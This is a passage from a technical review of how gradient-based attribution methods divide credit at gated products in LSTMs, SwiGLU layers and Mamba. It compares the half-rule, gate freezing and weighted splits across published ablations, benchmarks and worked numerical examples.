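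Part of the half-rule's failure probably comes from the sigmoid. Under the identity rule, scores can become huge near $z_g = 0$, as they can with the gate of the original GLU. In the arithmetic tests, Arras and colleagues added no stabilising term to prevent this. SiLU doesn't have this problem, so the LSTM results are weak evidence against halving in SwiGLU.

Signal-take-all also has an advantage on the arithmetic tasks, because the signal has to carry the numbers when the network has only one cell. It did worse in networks with more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that these larger networks also used their gates to store the numbers' values.

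### Events that act through the gate

Arras and colleagues also built a case where signal-take-all fails. In their game, an agent moves left and right along a line and collects coins, but coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM predicts the final reward from the record of a game. The network learned to store the moneybag pickup in memory and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter.

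Picking up the moneybag therefore affects the reward by opening a gate. Signal-take-all credited only the coins and gave the moneybag no relevance, whereas the half-rule and the proportional rule both gave it some. Arras and colleagues had disconnected the gates from the current input so that relevance would reach the input only through the signal, but the information still reached the gate through the memory. They show this on individual games and don't measure how often it happens, but one clear case is enough to show that a gate can carry information.

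A coin changes only the signal, so the signal should get the credit for it. The moneybag changes the gate, so it needs different treatment. Shapley shares with a nonzero reference make the same distinction, because a branch whose value matches its reference value gets a share of zero. A fixed pair of weights can't assign credit correctly for both events.

Lu, Odry and colleagues rejected signal-take-all for a similar reason in *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023). Their network classifies patients by severity of disability. It weights the types of brain scan with an attention mechanism that multiplies a tanh branch by a sigmoid branch. Both branches help determine the attention weights, so they divided relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two activations. They then inverted the parts of the scans that each method ranked highest.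 Once they inverted the top 40%, the classifier's performance fell further with their rule than with signal-take-all.

The data came from only 166 patients, so the evidence is modest. The rule also relies on both activations being bounded, which makes their sizes comparable. SwiGLU's up branch is unbounded, so the rule doesn't apply to SwiGLU.

### Does the argument apply to SiLU?

The Taylor argument needs a gate that is never zero, and SiLU is zero at zero. A SwiGLU neuron's output $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u$ is zero whenever $z = 0$ or $u = 0$, so the root can lie on either side. Arras and colleagues wrote before SwiGLU existed, but it is easy to apply their method to the two-input neuron from earlier, which has $z = 3$, $u = 5$ and an output of 14.29:

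| Root | Gate branch's term | Up branch's term |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 0$, gate unchanged | 0 | 14.29 |
| $z = 0$, up branch unchanged | 7.5 | 0 |
| Both zero | 0 | 0 |

The nearest root is now at $z = 0$, so the gate branch gets all the credit, although the straight line recovers only about half of the output. This choice of branch is arbitrary because it depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing the up branch's weights by 10 and multiplying the neuron's output weights by 10 leaves the layer's function unchanged, but $u$ becomes 0.5, the nearest root is then at $u = 0$, and the up branch gets all the credit.

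The LSTM argument does support something in SwiGLU, though not the single-branch rule. Written out in full, the neuron is a product of three factors:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)\,u = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\cdot z\cdot u$$

Only the sigmoid in SwiGLU resembles an LSTM gate. Treating it purely as a control means holding it constant in the backward pass, as the identity rule does. The remaining factor is $z\cdot u$, a product of two linear quantities, and the argument gives no reason to credit one more than the other.

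Whether trained models use the gate branch mainly for control may depend on the task. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests this in small language models for an internal signal that separates true from false statements. The feed-forward layers weaken this signal, and the paper tests which branch is responsible. It replaces one branch's activation at the last token with the average over a pair of prompts, which removes the difference between the prompts from that branch and leaves the other branch unchanged. In every model with a suitable gate, averaging the up branch recovered two to eight times as much of the signal as averaging the gate branch.

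For this signal, the up branch should receive most of the credit. But this holds only if the experimenter fixes the gate after SiLU. Fixing it before SiLU reverses the sign of the result, because SiLU of an average isn't the average of the SiLU values.

### Freezing one branch

Crediting only the up branch has a practical advantage, which follows from Theorem 5 in LibraGrad. If $f = f_1\odot f_2$ and the backward pass treats $f_1$ as a constant, then $f$ is complete for any $f_1$, as long as $f_2$ is complete. Halving needs both factors to be complete, so LibraGrad recommends scaling the two gradients when both factors are complete and freezing any factor that isn't. The normalisation freeze is an example of the second case, with one over the divisor as the frozen factor.

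In SwiGLU, the up branch is linear and therefore complete, but the gate branch isn't, because of SiLU. Freezing the whole gate branch corrects the total in one step, with no need for the identity rule:

```python
y = gate.detach() * up
```

Freezing the up branch instead does not remove SiLU's error. In the two-input neuron, the total would be 16.32 rather than 14.29, so this version still needs the identity rule.

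The scores for the two-input neuron show how much depends on this choice (all calculated from the formulas):

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate branch frozen | 5.72 | 8.57 | 14.29 |
| Up branch frozen, identity rule | 19.05 | −4.76 | 14.29 |
| Identity rule, then halved | 12.38 | 1.91 | 14.29 |
| Fall in output if set to zero alone | 15.10 | 6.43 | 21.53 |

Freezing the gate ranks $x_2$ first, but removing $x_1$ has more than twice the effect of removing $x_2$. This is because $x_1$ acts mostly by opening the gate, and freezing the gate leaves that effect out. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ affected only the up branch, the first row would be exactly right, and halving would give each input half the credit it should get.

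### An exact linear map for one input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes gates for a more ambitious purpose, which is to rewrite a whole language model as a linear function of its input. The method has three steps:

1. Treat the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the gates as constants in the backward pass.
2. Compute the full matrix of derivatives of the final output vector with respect to each token's embedding. Golden calls this the detached Jacobian, $J_i^+$.
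3. Multiply each matrix by its token's embedding and add the results.

The sum reproduces the model's output vector:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+(x)\,x_i$$

Golden reproduces the outputs of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, about as small as double-precision arithmetic allows. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't come close to reproducing them. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, spells out the SwiGLU step, which follows the single-branch rule by freezing the whole SiLU branch and leaving the up branch linear.

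The matrices are simple. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions account for most of each matrix, and many of them correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Golden also applies a matrix computed from a phrase such as "The Golden Gate" while the model continues an unrelated sentence. Qwen 3 8B then describes a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot examples, but they suggest that the matrices capture some of the meaning the model works with.

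The map is exact only for the prompt it came from, as Golden acknowledges, and a short distance away it is very different. In the two-input neuron, the frozen gate gives the linear function $2.86x_1 + 8.57x_2$, which equals 14.29 at (2, 1). If both inputs double, this function gives 28.6, but the neuron outputs 59.9. Golden replies that language models only ever receive the embeddings of actual tokens, so their behaviour in between matters less. That is fair if the goal is to describe one computation, but an attribution is often meant to predict what would happen without a token, and the map can't do that if the token also set the gates.

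The map also leaves out how the model computed it. Each token's matrix depends on the entire prompt but multiplies only that token's embedding. As in the moneybag problem, if a word only opens a gate for another word or directs attention to it, the effect shows up in the other word's matrix and the first word gets no credit.

Exactness also doesn't show that freezing the gate was the right choice, because many linear functions have the same value at a single point. The identity rule followed by halving turns the same neuron into $6.19x_1 + 1.91x_2$, which also equals 14.29 at (2, 1). In a model without biases, any complete backward pass gives an exact linear map in this sense, including one that credits only the gate branch. Checking the reconstruction error therefore tests only whether the software works and the rule is complete.

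### Weights chosen by experiment

Layer-wise Target Propagation makes the weights adjustable, so one can measure which work best. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues first posted the method as *Dual Path Attribution*, after the two kinds of path it separates. Content paths run through the values in attention and the up branch in the feed-forward layer. Control paths run through the queries, keys and gate branch. The weights must sum to one in each kind of layer:

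$$\mu_{\text{gate}} + \mu_{\text{up}} = 1, \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1$$

Jantsch and colleagues give each kind of path half the credit by default. Their main reasons are conservation and the lack of a reason to favour either side. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also splits the signal equally in gated layers.

In their sensitivity study, Jantsch and colleagues first changed the weights in attention and the feed-forward layers together. With a content share of $p$, the values and the up branch each get $p$, the gate branch gets $1-p$, and the queries and keys get $(1-p)/2$ each. They evaluated the resulting attributions with their combined measure from removal tests. On the factual prompts of Known 1000, attribution scores for input tokens were most faithful with 50–70% on content, while those for attention heads and neurons were most faithful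 with about 20%.

This comparison can't say much about SwiGLU, because attention changes at the same time. In an appendix, Jantsch and colleagues therefore keep the attention weights at their defaults and vary only the split between gate and up. They test input tokens on IMDb film reviews and components on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and higher scores are better:

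| Up branch's share | Input tokens (IMDb) | Up branch's share | Components (names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.42 | 0 | 144.35 |
| 0.2 | 38.06 | 0.1 | 153.37 |
| 0.4 | 38.88 | 0.2 | 148.56 |
| 0.5 | 38.26 | 0.3 | 132.52 |
| 0.6 | 36.93 | 0.5 | 87.74 |
| 0.9 | 29.56 | 0.7 | 56.83 |
| 1 | 26.15 | 1 | 45.04 |

For input tokens, any up share from 0.2 to 0.6 works about equally well, including the equal split. For components, the gate branch should get about 90% of the credit, and the equal split scores more than 40% below the best split. In both columns, giving all the credit to the up branch is the worst option. Giving it all to the gate branch is better, which is the reverse of what the LSTM experiments found.

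The preference for control in the component scores seems to come from the feed-forward gate, not attention. When Jantsch and colleagues varied only the weights in attention on the same task, the best share for the values was 0.5. Shifting attention toward control along with the gate lowered the best score from 153 to about 114.

The study also tests Golden's map indirectly. With all the weight on content paths, the backward pass freezes attention weights, gates and normalisation divisors, the same three things Golden freezes. This setting scored 27.44 on the reviews and 30.04 on the names, compared with 38.26 and 87.74 for the equal split, so a backward pass can reproduce the output exactly and still rank the parts of the model poorly.

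There are reasons not to adopt a 90% gate share yet. The separate sweep covers one model and one task of each kind, and the results come from a single run. Component scores can exceed 100 because the model is sometimes more confident with only the top-ranked components than with all of them. A high score therefore partly reflects leaving out components that lower the model's confidence in the answer. Jantsch and colleagues also chose the best weights on the same data they used to score them, so the advantage may shrink on other prompts.

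They suggest adapting the weights to the task. The moneybag and coins example may be a reason to go further and set the weights for each neuron according to how much each of its branches changes, as the two-prompt correction for attribution patching would do. Scores for input tokens usually come from a single prompt, so their weights would still depend on the choice of reference.

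## Do the corrections make attributions more faithful?

Corrected gradients beat ordinary ones in most published tests, often by a wide margin. But most methods correct attention, normalisation and the gated product together, so their results don't show how much the correction for the gated product contributes. Two experiments, one on an image transformer with SwiGLU layers and one on Mamba, left out only that correction. In both, faithfulness fell by roughly 7% to 15%.

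### Leaving out only the SwiGLU correction

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on image classifiers from eight model families. They ran the deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the loss of accuracy, so higher is better. They also ran a segmentation test on 5,000 pictures, checking how well the high attribution scores matched the outline of the object. Segmentation is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because high scores on the object count as correct even if the model relied on the background.

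Their main method is FullGrad+, which adds up the Input×Gradient scores from every layer and the scores for the biases. These are averages over seven models:

| Method | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Input×Gradient | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Input×Gradient with LibraGrad | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| AttnLRP | 44.9 | 50.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 43.4 |
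| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 64.2 | 67.9 |

AttnLRP, which also applies halving at gated products, matches corrected Input×Gradient on deletion. The backward pass is the same, so the further rise to 64.2 comes from summing attributions across layers.

The corrections improve nearly all the results, though Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal. One exception is GradCAM+, also a gradient method, whose segmentation score on the model DeiT3-H fell from 60.3 to 46.7. Another is Input×Gradient, whose deletion score on a set of medical X-rays fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

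Only one of the seven models, EVA2-S, has SwiGLU layers. Its Input×Gradient deletion score rose from 32.3 to 64.1, a gain of 31.8 points and almost twice the next largest. One would expect this if the gated product added an error that the other models don't have. With FullGrad+, however, EVA2-S gained 24 points, while two models without gated products gained about 30. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of gating.

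The ablation on EVA2-S is more informative, because it removes one correction at a time and keeps the others:

| FullGrad+ on EVA2-S | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Without the SiLU correction | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Without bias scores | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| Without halving at SwiGLU | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Without the attention correction | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Without the normalisation freeze | 49.9 | 72.1 |
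| Without the attention correction and the freeze | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| No corrections | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Without the halving, the deletion score drops by 4.7 points, about a fifth of the total gain from LibraGrad. On segmentation the drop is 8.3 points, the largest for any single correction. These differences aren't noise, since the reported uncertainties are at most 0.3 points. However, they come from a single model.

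This version also keeps the normalisation freeze, so credit doubles at every gated layer on a path. The loss of 4.7 points suggests that the uneven doubling changes the ranking noticeably in this model but doesn't ruin it. Some of the loss may be specific to FullGrad+, which adds up scores from all layers. Without halving, the scores from early layers are too large. An ablation with Input×Gradient would avoid this problem.

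The SiLU correction made almost no difference. Mehri and colleagues explain that activations often fall in saturated regimes, where SiLU is nearly zero or nearly linear. So the large errors a SiLU gate can cause in theory, such as attributions with the wrong sign, seem to matter little for the ranking in EVA2-S.

The corrections also interact. Removing the freeze alone hurts deletion more than removing both the freeze and the attention correction. The 4.7 points therefore measure the effect of halving when the other corrections are in place, and adding halving alone to an ordinary gradient could have a different effect.

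The completeness errors follow a different pattern. FullGrad with LibraGrad had an error of 0.0 on all seven models, while 50-step Integrated Gradients averaged 6.2 and AttnLRP averaged 13.6. On EVA2-S, Integrated Gradients had an error of 4.8 and AttnLRP 2.2. The method of Ali and colleagues had an error of 1,233 on EVA2-S but only 29.5 on ViT-L. This method freezes attention weights and normalisation divisors but has no rule for gated products, so compounded doubling could explain its error on EVA2-S. Doubling can't be the only cause of large errors, because the same method had an error of 139 on BEiT2-L, which has no gated product.

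That method's total was far worse than that of Integrated Gradients, with an error of 1,233. It still produced the better ranking for EVA2-S, scoring 48.0 on deletion compared with 34.8 for Integrated Gradients.

### Halving or freezing Mamba's gate

In MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a similar ablation on the product inside a Mamba block, where a SiLU gate multiplies the output of the running state. They removed parts of the input in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and tracked the logit of the predicted class. Their score is the area between the two curves. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

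| Backward pass | Film reviews (Mamba-130M) | ImageNet (Vim-S) |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the identity rule for SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without halving at the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate frozen instead of halved | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without freezing the state-update parameters | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Leaving out the halving lowered the score by 13% on the reviews and 15% on the images. The SiLU correction again mattered much less, and correcting Mamba's state update mattered by far the most.

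Freezing the gate restores the correct total, apart from biases, but it gave worse rankings than leaving the credit doubled (see the frozen-gate row). How a rule divides the credit can therefore matter more than whether the total is right. This agrees with the weight sweep by Jantsch and colleagues, in which crediting only the up branch was the worst choice for SwiGLU.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the opposite choice, freezing the state's output, because that branch carries information from earlier in the sequence. The result may not transfer fully to SwiGLU, because both SwiGLU branches read the same token's vector, whereas one Mamba branch brings in much more information from other tokens than the other does.

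### Leaving out the halving in language models

GIM combines halving with the normalisation freeze and a softmax whose backward pass uses a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. Edin and colleagues tested it on six text datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They measured comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

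For their ablation they removed each of the three parts in turn on five models, all of which have gated layers: Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B. The effect of removing the halving was sometimes drastic. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness for Gemma-2 2B fell from 0.59 to 0.09. The averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset, calculated from their results, are:

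| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Without the normalisation freeze | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Removing the halving lowered comprehensiveness in all 30 combinations. The halving is the most valuable part of the method in this experiment, whereas on EVA2-S the freeze mattered most for deletion.

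However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of halving at the gated product. Edin and colleagues removed halving at three products at once, two of them in attention. Without halving, queries and keys receive four times their corrected share of credit, while values and the two branches of each gated layer receive twice theirs. Any of these could account for most of the drop in faithfulness. LibraGrad avoids the problem in attention by freezing the attention weights, which may be why halving looks less important in that method. Removing halving only at the gated product in GIM would show whether the drop comes mainly from attention or from the gated layers, and would add just one row to the ablation.

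The loss of comprehensiveness may grow with model depth. Llama-3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, lost 0.15 on average, while the other four models, which have between 26 and 36 layers, lost between 0.29 and 0.38. This pattern is consistent with doubling that compounds across layers, but the models come from three different families, and credit also compounds through the uncorrected products in attention.

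The freeze helped less consistently than the halving. For Qwen-2.5 3B, removing the freeze raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets (from 0.63 to 0.81 on the hate-speech data) but worsened sufficiency on five of the six. Whether the freeze helps this model therefore depends on the measure.

Edin and colleagues also compared GIM with AttnLRP on three Llama and two Qwen models. Averaged over the same six datasets:

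| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Both corrected methods did much better than the ordinary gradient. GIM had the higher comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations and AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in the other 4. Both methods halve the gradient at the gated product, so the small difference between them is not evidence for or against that correction.

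### Finding circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find a circuit, a small part of the model that performs a particular task. The method scores the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers. The test keeps the highest-scoring connections, replaces the activations on all the others with values from another prompt, and measures the share of the model's performance that remains. The main score averages this share over circuits of different sizes.

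GIM averaged 2.13 on this benchmark. Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients, the best gradient baseline with a full set of scores, averaged 1.56. Ordinary attribution patching reached 0.93, and random scores 0.27.

Circuits that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score 1. A score of 2.13 means that the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did, because they left out connections that work against it. Identifying those connections is useful, but it isn't the same as reproducing the model. A second score on the benchmark penalises circuits for performing either better or worse than the full model, and on that score GIM was only comparable to the Integrated Gradients baseline. Edin and colleagues suspect that this is because the second score uses the absolute values of the attributions, so GIM gains nothing from distinguishing helpful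 connections from harmful ones. Another reason could be that GIM's circuits exceed the full model's performance.

One task on the benchmark allows a comparison with a model that has no gated product. On indirect object identification, where the model has to choose between two names, the main scores were:

| Method | GPT-2 (no gate) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
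| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| With Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.54 |

Compared with ordinary attribution patching, GIM gained 1.04 on GPT-2 and between 1.69 and 2.25 on the gated models. The larger gains fit the idea that gated products add to the gradient's error. But compared with the Integrated Gradients version, GIM gained about 0.4 on every model, gated or not, possibly because Integrated Gradients already corrects much of the product's error by averaging slopes along a path. Four models are too few to establish this, and GPT-2 is also smaller and older than most of the others.

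Arora and colleagues ran RelP, with the half-rule, on the same benchmark with Llama 3.1, but reported only the second score, for which lower is better. RelP and ordinary attribution patching, which uses the uncorrected gradient, both averaged 0.08, even though Arora and colleagues had picked the best of several RelP variants. They still call RelP the best-performing method. For connections between whole heads and layers, the corrections seem to improve the first score but barely improve the second.

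Their results for individual neurons are stronger. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". For each type of sentence, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then set all but the top-scoring neurons to their average activation and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough for near-perfect faithfulness. RelP outperformed Integrated Gradients in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

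This supports RelP as a practical method, but it doesn't test the half-rule, because the comparison is with Integrated Gradients, which handles products in its own way, and because RelP also freezes attention weights, normalisation divisors and the sigmoid in SiLU.

The half-rule can't have affected the ranking much in one part of the study, where Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. The best version blocked the gradient at all feed-forward layers between the two neurons, so every remaining path passes through only one gated product, the target neuron's own. Halving at that product scales all the connections into the neuron equally and leaves their order unchanged. This version recovered over 80% of the model's performance with a tenth of the candidate connections.

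Arora and colleagues also checked some neurons by changing their activations directly. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP gave a high score to a neuron that responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Changing this one neuron's activation made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 such questions. So RelP found a neuron that affects the answer, though an ordinary gradient might have found it too.

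### Agreement with activation patching

A more direct check compares each component's estimated effect with its measured effect. In RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this on 100 sentence pairs for indirect object identification, where the second sentence swaps the two names. They calculated the correlation between the estimates and the effects measured by activation patching, with 1 as perfect agreement.

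Their headline result is a rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 has no gated product, so the half-rule played no part in it. The gated models are Qwen2 and Gemma2, and their figures are less dramatic. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Gated | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
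| GPT-2 Small | No | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | No | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.461 → 0.965 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.695 → 0.874 | 0.879 → 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Yes | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.684 → 0.922 | 0.933 → 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | Yes | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 |

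For feed-forward outputs, the gains are larger in the models without gated products. Ordinary attribution patching also did fairly well on two of the gated models, with correlations of 0.717 and 0.910. If the gated product were the main reason attribution patching fails, we would expect ordinary patching to do poorly on gated models and the corrections to help those models more. The residual stream results fit that expectation better, with gains of 0.24 to 0.38 in the gated models and 0.11 to 0.18 in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M, although GPT-2 Small gained 0.22.

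RelP made three changes to the backward pass of the gated models: the normalisation freeze, the identity rule and the half-rule. (It also has a rule for freezing the attention weights, but this experiment didn't use it.) The GPT-2 results show that the first two changes can produce very large gains without the third. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't run the gated models without the half-rule, so its contribution is unknown and could be negative.

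The half-rule may reduce RelP's agreement with patching. This is worth testing because halving is least accurate when the two prompts are very similar, as they are here. Correlation ignores a common factor, so only uneven errors would lower it. RelP improves agreement overall, so any such harm is smaller than the benefit of its other changes, but RelP without the half-rule might agree with patching even better. Qwen2-7B has the most room for improvement, since even RelP reaches a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62 on it.

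Jantsch and colleagues made a similar comparison for Layer-wise Target Propagation, using all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 200 examples of the same task. The correlation with activation patching was 0.80, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them do almost nothing on this task and their order is mostly noise. These figures are for the complete method, and there is no matching figure for an ordinary gradient, so they don't show what the correction at the gated product adds.

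### Removal tests with Layer-wise Target Propagation

The token-removal tests described at the start gave Input×Gradient a score barely above random on two of three datasets. Jantsch and colleagues' own method did much better, but so did some simple baselines that use attention weights:

| Ranking of tokens | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (reading) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
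| Attention weights, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Averaging the attention weights works almost as well as the method on reading comprehension, where the answer is in one short passage. The method's lead is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues credit this to following both content and control paths.

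The results for heads and neurons are mixed. On the factual prompts, Layer-wise Target Propagation scored 123.50, ahead of 81.39 for attribution patching and 92.77 for ranking attention heads by activation size. On indirect object identification, it scored 86.87, slightly above attribution patching (84.39) but below the activation ranking (92.92). Jantsch and colleagues note that the method's curve rises much earlier, then falls as components that oppose the answer are added back, which lowers its score.

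None of this evidence isolates the effect of correcting the gated product. The method also changes the backward pass through attention and normalisation, and the main comparisons don't include AttnLRP, RelP or GIM. The weight sweep for gated layers varies only how the two branches divide the credit. The weights always sum to one, so no setting gives each branch full credit, as the ordinary gradient does.

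The method's scores also don't come close to adding up to the logit. Their average gap was 0.73, where zero would be an exact match, compared with 1.01 for Input×Gradient. Jantsch and colleagues trace the loss to the softmax in attention, which absorbs about 2.3% of the relevance per layer. Over Llama's 32 layers, that adds up to nearly the whole gap, so the gated product doesn't seem to be the cause.

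The table lists the experiments in order of how directly they test the correction at the gated product:

| Study | Gated model | Correction left out | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehri and colleagues, LibraGrad | Yes (EVA2-S) | Halving at SwiGLU only | Deletion 71.7 → 67.0; segmentation 79.4 → 71.1 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, MambaLRP | Yes, but not SwiGLU | Halving at Mamba's gate only | Reviews 1.978 → 1.721; images 4.715 → 4.022 |
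| Edin and colleagues, GIM | Yes (five models) | Halving at the gate and at two products in attention | Average comprehensiveness 0.67 → 0.36 |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, RelP | Yes (Qwen2, Gemma2) | All corrections together | Feed-forward correlation 0.981 → 0.717, 0.622 → 0.471 and 0.952 → 0.910 |
| Jantsch and colleagues, Layer-wise Target Propagation | Yes (Llama 3.1) | All corrections together (Input×Gradient instead) | Film reviews 30.17 → 1.69 |
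| Arora and colleagues, neuron circuits | Yes (Llama 3.1) | None; Integrated Gradients replaces RelP | Less faithful circuits in almost all settings |

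## Do attributions that add up to the output show what mattered?

Attributions that add up to the output don't show what mattered on their own. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs, so complete methods can disagree about which input mattered most. With the half-rule, scores can also depend on the order in which a network multiplies its factors, even though the order doesn't affect the output. The rule can also give only half the credit to a component whose removal would reduce the whole product to zero. Both problems come from splitting a joint effect into separate scores, so some researchers study the joint effects directly.

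### The order of multiplication

A network can compute $x^2y$ as $(x\cdot x)\cdot y$ or as $x\cdot(x\cdot y)$. In the first case, the half-rule gives half of the credit to $y$ and half to the inner product $x\cdot x$, which passes all of it on to $x$. In the second case, the outer $x$ gets one half, and the inner $x$ and $y$ get a quarter each. The table shows each input's share of the output, calculated from the definitions:

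| Method | $x$ | $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-rule, $(x\cdot x)\cdot y$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half-rule, $x\cdot(x\cdot y)$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero, either order | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the two inputs, either order | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient, either order | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fall in output if set to zero alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Integrated Gradients does not depend on the order of multiplication because it uses only the gradient of the whole function, which is the same for both networks. It gives $x$ two thirds of the credit because $x$ appears twice as a factor. The Shapley value counts $x$ as one player, and the product is zero unless both players are present, so each gets half. The two methods give different attributions even though both are complete and neither depends on the order.

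*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example against AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues. When 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the factors, but when it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero changes the product from 24 to 0.

The rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* made this one of its axioms and showed that LRP can break it in ReLU networks. Later work found the same problem with batch normalisation.

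The half-rule favours factors that enter late. In $((a\cdot b)\cdot c)\cdot d$, it gives $d$ one half, $c$ one quarter, and $a$ and $b$ one eighth each, although the product depends equally on all four. In a deep gated model, information that enters near the output could get too much credit for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. Nobody can simply reorder the products in a trained SwiGLU model, because SiLU, normalisation and residual connections lie between them. If the aim is to explain the model's internal parts, the scores should depend on how the model is built, since a neuron that computes $x\cdot x$ exists in only one of the two networks. The dependence is harder to defend for input tokens, because two models could give the same output for every possible text and still get different scores for the same word.

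Even a single SwiGLU neuron involves a choice of this kind. Its output can be written as a product of three factors, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\cdot z\cdot u$. Splitting the credit equally among them gives the gate branch two thirds, because the first two factors both come from that branch. Freezing the sigmoid and splitting the credit equally between $z$ and $u$ gives it one half.

### Comparing scores with leave-one-out

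Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and records how much the output changes. It satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on the model's outputs. You et al. use it as their reference for which inputs mattered.

For a direct test of grouping, they built two networks with attention but no softmax, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Without the softmax, attention is a plain product of queries, keys and values, so either multiplication can come first. The two networks shared their weights and computed the same function. The correlations between pixel scores were:

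| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP gave noticeably different scores for the two networks and didn't agree with leave-one-out on either. Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical scores, but those scores were negatively correlated with the effects of removing pixels. Completeness and implementation invariance together therefore don't guarantee that scores match the effects of removal. However, this result comes from one small, artificial model with 85% accuracy.

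The second experiment used BERT, a language model with 12 layers, on two sets of film reviews: single sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDb. It compared AttnLRP with the method of Ali and colleagues, which freezes the attention weights and sends all the relevance through the values. The removal score is again the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant tokens first. Higher is better in every column:

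| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal | IMDb: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
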